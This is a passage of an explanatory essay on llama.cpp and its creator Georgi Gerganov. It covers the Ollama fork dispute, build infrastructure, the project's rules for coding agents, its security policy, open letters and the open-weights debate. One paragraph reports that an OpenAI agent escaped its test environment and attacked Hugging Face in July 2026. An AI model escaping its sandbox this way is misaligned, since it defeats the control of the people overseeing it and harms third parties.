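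When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Gerganov looked at Ollama's changes to ggml and criticised them. He found "too much branching" in the kernels for MXFP4, the model's 4-bit format. A GPU runs the same instruction on many pieces of data at once, so when a kernel branches, part of the chip sits idle while the rest takes the other path. He also called Ollama's version of attention sinks, another feature of the model, "really inefficient", and expected performance to be "quite bad".

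Ollama replied that it had checked its implementation against OpenAI's own and pointed to speed tests by a user it hadn't paid. The person who responded, apparently Gerganov again, was polite about the effort but bluntly criticized the graph, which showed text generation getting faster as the context grew. That shouldn't happen, because the computer has to read more cached results for every new token. He asked whether Ollama was cutting the context off at 8,000 tokens, which would mean the 16,000-token test had measured a shorter text.

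The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Ollama defended the correctness of its output, while Gerganov mostly criticized the program's speed. His technical points are specific enough for another programmer to check, which makes them more persuasive than the general complaints on either side.

Users had a more immediate problem with incompatible model files. Sleeping Robots says that Ollama's engine lacked support for some of the data types in the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Conversely, one user found that llama.cpp couldn't load the copy of gpt-oss that Ollama had downloaded, though it had loaded Ollama's copies of other models. A common format like GGUF is meant to prevent this. More charitable commenters said that Ollama had forked ggml to have the model working on release day, and that new models often have compatibility problems for longer than this one did.

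llama.cpp's MIT licence requires little more than attribution, but a summary of *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama* accuses Ollama of ignoring a complaint about attribution for more than 400 days before adding one line about llama.cpp to its README. Gerganov's comments on gpt-oss are about engineering and don't accuse Ollama of breaking the licence. Because he chose MIT, he can't require a company to contribute its improvements back or to write efficient kernels. The same summary says Ollama silently falls back to a bare prompt when it doesn't recognise a model's chat template, which fits Gerganov's later diagnosis of problems with local agents.

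The episode is discouraging for anyone counting on a fork as protection against Nvidia. If its critics are right, Ollama had trouble keeping up even with investors, a popular product and free access to all of llama.cpp's code. In 2025 it still used llama.cpp for models that its own engine couldn't run, and Sun lists it among the tools that llama.cpp powers.

The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Ollama was competing with an original that was very well maintained. If an owner let llama.cpp decline, many of its contributors would have a reason to move to the fork, which would give it the contributors Ollama's version lacked. A lot would then depend on whether Gerganov and the other full-time maintainers moved too, and Nvidia is setting aside up to a billion dollars to retain Hugging Face's employees.

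### Version numbers and build machines

Two practical changes in 2026 affect how easily other people can rely on llama.cpp or leave it. The first is version 1.0.0, which Bevenius and his co-authors announced with compatibility rules. By the usual convention, the first digit of a version number changes only when an update may break programs written for the old version. Application developers can then take version 1.1 without much worry and put off 2.0 until they have time to test it. Ollama had said it was missing roughly this kind of stability, but the rules came too late to prevent the fork. Stable rules would also help a future fork, because applications could switch to any replacement that kept the same interface.

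The second change makes leaving harder. Computers have to build and test every proposed change to llama.cpp for many combinations of operating system and chip. One full run takes more than 100 separate jobs, and GitHub lets a free project run 20 at a time. At this autumn's rate of about 23 accepted changes a day, even one full run per change would mean at least 2,300 jobs a day, and each of the 20 slots would have to finish one about every 12 minutes around the clock. The real load is higher because contributors usually revise their code and test it again.

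The team has therefore moved build work onto Hugging Face's services. In June, Hugging Face (2026) described the method for another of its projects, Trackio. GitHub still controls the process, but Hugging Face's computers do the work, including tests on Nvidia GPUs that most open-source projects can't easily get from GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub, so llama.cpp already depended on a large company for its builds. It now depends partly on Hugging Face instead, which Nvidia may own by the middle of 2027.

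Owners of other hardware can still take part in testing by asking ggml-org for a token and connecting their machines. The project's instructions for doing this include test commands for chips from Intel and the Chinese company Moore Threads. AMD or Intel could supply machines this way if Hugging Face ever stopped doing so. Developers who forked the project could quickly copy the test scripts, but they would need to find their own computers to run them on, with every kind of chip they meant to support.

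## What Gerganov has and has not said about AI risk and policy

Gerganov has said publicly that the software for running local models should stay independent. He has made no known statement on whether the models are dangerous or how governments should regulate them. He discusses neither question in the 2023 interview, his X post about Nvidia, or the two 2026 comments on coding agents as Willison quotes them.

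Those texts are only part of what he has written. He spends much of his working day reviewing code on GitHub, and any of the discussions there could contain a remark about misuse or regulation, so the most anyone can say is that he hasn't made a prominent statement.

Gerganov has expressed enthusiasm for the technology. He mentioned no dangers when he praised it in the X post, and the ggml.ai team discussed none when it wrote about open-source superintelligence in February. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and many researchers consider it the most dangerous kind of AI. The team may have used the word loosely, since the models people run at home are well short of that level.

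### Meta's terms for LLaMA

Access to models came up once in the 2023 interview with The Changelog, when a host asked about Meta's strict terms for the LLaMA weights. Gerganov said that he had applied for access and that "of course" he had read the terms, adding, "So I'm not distributing it, so I think that's totally fine." The conversation then turned to jokes about licence agreements that nobody reads.

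He treated the question as one about complying with a licence. He had published a program, and users had to find the weights themselves. This wasn't hard, because someone had leaked them online about a week before llama.cpp came out. Nobody in the interview mentioned the leak or asked whether Meta was right to restrict access. The exchange was light-hearted and concerned a program only a few days old, so it is weak evidence of who Gerganov thinks is responsible for what people do with a model.

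### Untrusted models and AI-written code

llama.cpp's maintainers do have a written policy on dangerous models, but it concerns danger to the person running them. In llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, as it stood in early 2026, they tell users to run models from unknown developers in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. A bug in the program that reads a model file could let a malicious file take over the computer. A model connected to tools could also run harmful commands. The maintainers warn that there are no reliable methods for detecting malicious models, and they advise against using llama.cpp's server on an untrusted network.

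The policy doesn't deal with users who want to do harm. A sandbox can keep a malicious model away from a user's files, but it doesn't stop the user from asking a model for help with a cyberattack.

Gerganov's visible part in the policy is small. In January 2026, the developer ngxson clarified which server features the policy doesn't cover (*security*, 2026). One was support for MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside tools. ngxson considered this feature unsafe on a public server and intended only for private use. Gerganov wrote "Yup, looks good" once the change was in, and reminded another developer to let authors merge their own changes. ngxson mentions that Gerganov also commented on a related change about denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a server unusable. He evidently follows the policy and approved this change, but he didn't explain the thinking behind it.

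The rules on AI-written contributions bear more directly on how much freedom AI systems should have. In llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for contributors and their coding agents, the maintainers order any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove llama.cpp from its list of projects to contribute to. An agent working for a person may not write that person's replies to reviewers. If the person asks it to submit code, it must first warn them that automated submissions can lead to a ban. These instructions work only on agents that read and obey them, so the maintainers also reserve the right to close submissions and ban contributors.

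The maintainers rewrote this file in June 2026. They now accept AI-generated code from contributors who fully understand it, can debug it themselves and can discuss it without AI help. The previous version already had almost the same three conditions, and both versions require a human to have written most of the code. The contributors' guide, *CONTRIBUTING.md*, had also ruled out changes that were "fully or predominantly AI-generated".

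llama.cpp's rules for security reports became stricter. An older version of its *Security Policy* let people use AI to find flaws and write reports if they disclosed it and checked the result carefully. By early 2026 the maintainers were refusing reports written exclusively by AI and asking for a working demonstration of each flaw.

The maintainers say they ban autonomous agents because of their workload, though the ban could be mistaken for a safety measure. Reviewing changes takes time, they must support accepted code indefinitely, and they can use their own AI tools if they want AI-written code. Gerganov himself is not known to have explained these rules, though he spends enough time reviewing code to have the same problem.

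### Open letters and the break-in at Hugging Face

Three open letters have given people in Gerganov's field a chance to take a public position. The first was Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It is unconfirmed whether Gerganov signed the statement, and he has no known comment on it.

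Gerganov couldn't have signed the second letter as an individual, because Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, lists only organisations, more than 270 by early August. Huang says he coauthored it. Nvidia, Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio all signed. ggml.ai isn't on the list, but it had been part of Hugging Face for five months by then. Hugging Face's signature is poor evidence of what one employee thinks, and Gerganov has made no known comment on this letter either.

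The third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out four days later. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The tools are meant to make it possible to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

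Gerganov has made no known comment on this letter, and his signature is unconfirmed. Searching for his name can't fully settle whether he signed, because a first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 267 anonymous signatories as well as 867 named ones. The letter was also meant for employees of frontier AI companies, and Hugging Face, which mostly hosts other people's models, may not count as one. Nor is the letter closely related to his work. The signatories were worried about competing companies using AI to automate AI research, whereas llama.cpp runs models that have already been trained.

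Gerganov had a more direct reason to comment on the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, since he worked there. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI reportedly didn't know until Hugging Face published details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Gerganov has made no known statement about it, and he had little need to, since the chief executive was already speaking for the company.

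### The dispute over open weights

Gerganov's work determines how many people can use a released model, so it affects the argument about open weights whether or not he takes part.

The signatories of the Microsoft letter argue that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling advanced AI, let organisations keep control of their data, and allow many researchers to look for flaws. They say closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways "that outsiders cannot detect". They also argue that people defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models about as capable as the attackers'. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* emphasises ownership more, describing open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI.

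The letter also concedes the other side's main point, that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can fix the model for everyone or switch it off, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train them further to remove the refusals. When the model runs locally, no provider sees the requests, so nobody can notice a pattern of misuse and close the account.

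Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, didn't sign. Willison reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later, warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, so the two sides are closer on the law than they might appear. They differ more on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while the letter's signatories defend the technique as widely used and legitimate, and want narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying.

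The privacy of local inference comes from the same fact, so llama.cpp's developers can't offer the privacy without the secrecy.

How much harm this could do depends on who gains access to which models. A well-funded attacker can rent data-centre hardware and doesn't need llama.cpp. The program mainly helps people with ordinary computers, which can't yet run the strongest models. That is reassuring for now, but every gain in efficiency lets home computers run more capable ones.

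The signatories' point about defence is stronger for some threats than for others. A software company can use a capable open model to find a flaw and may be able to fix it within days. Defenders against a biological attack might need a new vaccine, and having the same model as the attacker wouldn't let them make and distribute one that quickly.

### Why Gerganov might have stayed silent

Perhaps Gerganov, as an engineer, simply sticks to engineering. In the 2023 interview he readily admitted the limits of his knowledge. He told the hosts not to trust him on everything about Python and transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, because he was new to the subject. When they speculated about Apple's plans for AI, someone, apparently Gerganov, replied, "I'm not really competent." A person so careful about neighbouring technical subjects could easily decide not to comment on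 biological weapons or legislation. He doesn't even emphasize privacy, which would be an obvious selling point for his software.

This can't be the whole explanation, because he does speak about wider matters when the project's independence is at stake. Since February he has also had an employer with a public position on open weights, which gives him a reason to be discreet whatever his own views. The public record would look much the same whether he was unconcerned about the risks, privately worried or undecided.

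One could also argue that building llama.cpp is itself a policy position. Companies enforce many of their rules on AI by refusing requests, keeping logs and closing accounts, and governments can require them to do so. These controls don't apply to a model running at home. Gerganov chose a licence that doesn't restrict what people use the program for, and he wrote in the X post that he wanted to make AI "truly available to everyone". That goal, which he works on full-time, reflects a view about who should have the technology.

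The argument is convincing about the effects of his work, but it doesn't show what he believes about risk. The programmer antirez, for example, strongly believes that AI may be very dangerous in the near future, yet he argued in July 2026 that open-weight models are the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model. Gerganov might agree, or he might be happy for people to run today's models at home but want limits on much stronger ones. His words and work are good evidence that he favours wide access to local AI, but not that he thinks the dangers are small or opposes regulation.

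He might have to be more explicit if a government required inference software to block certain models. llama.cpp's maintainers would have to decide whether to add the check, and because the code is open, any user who knew how to compile the program could remove it.
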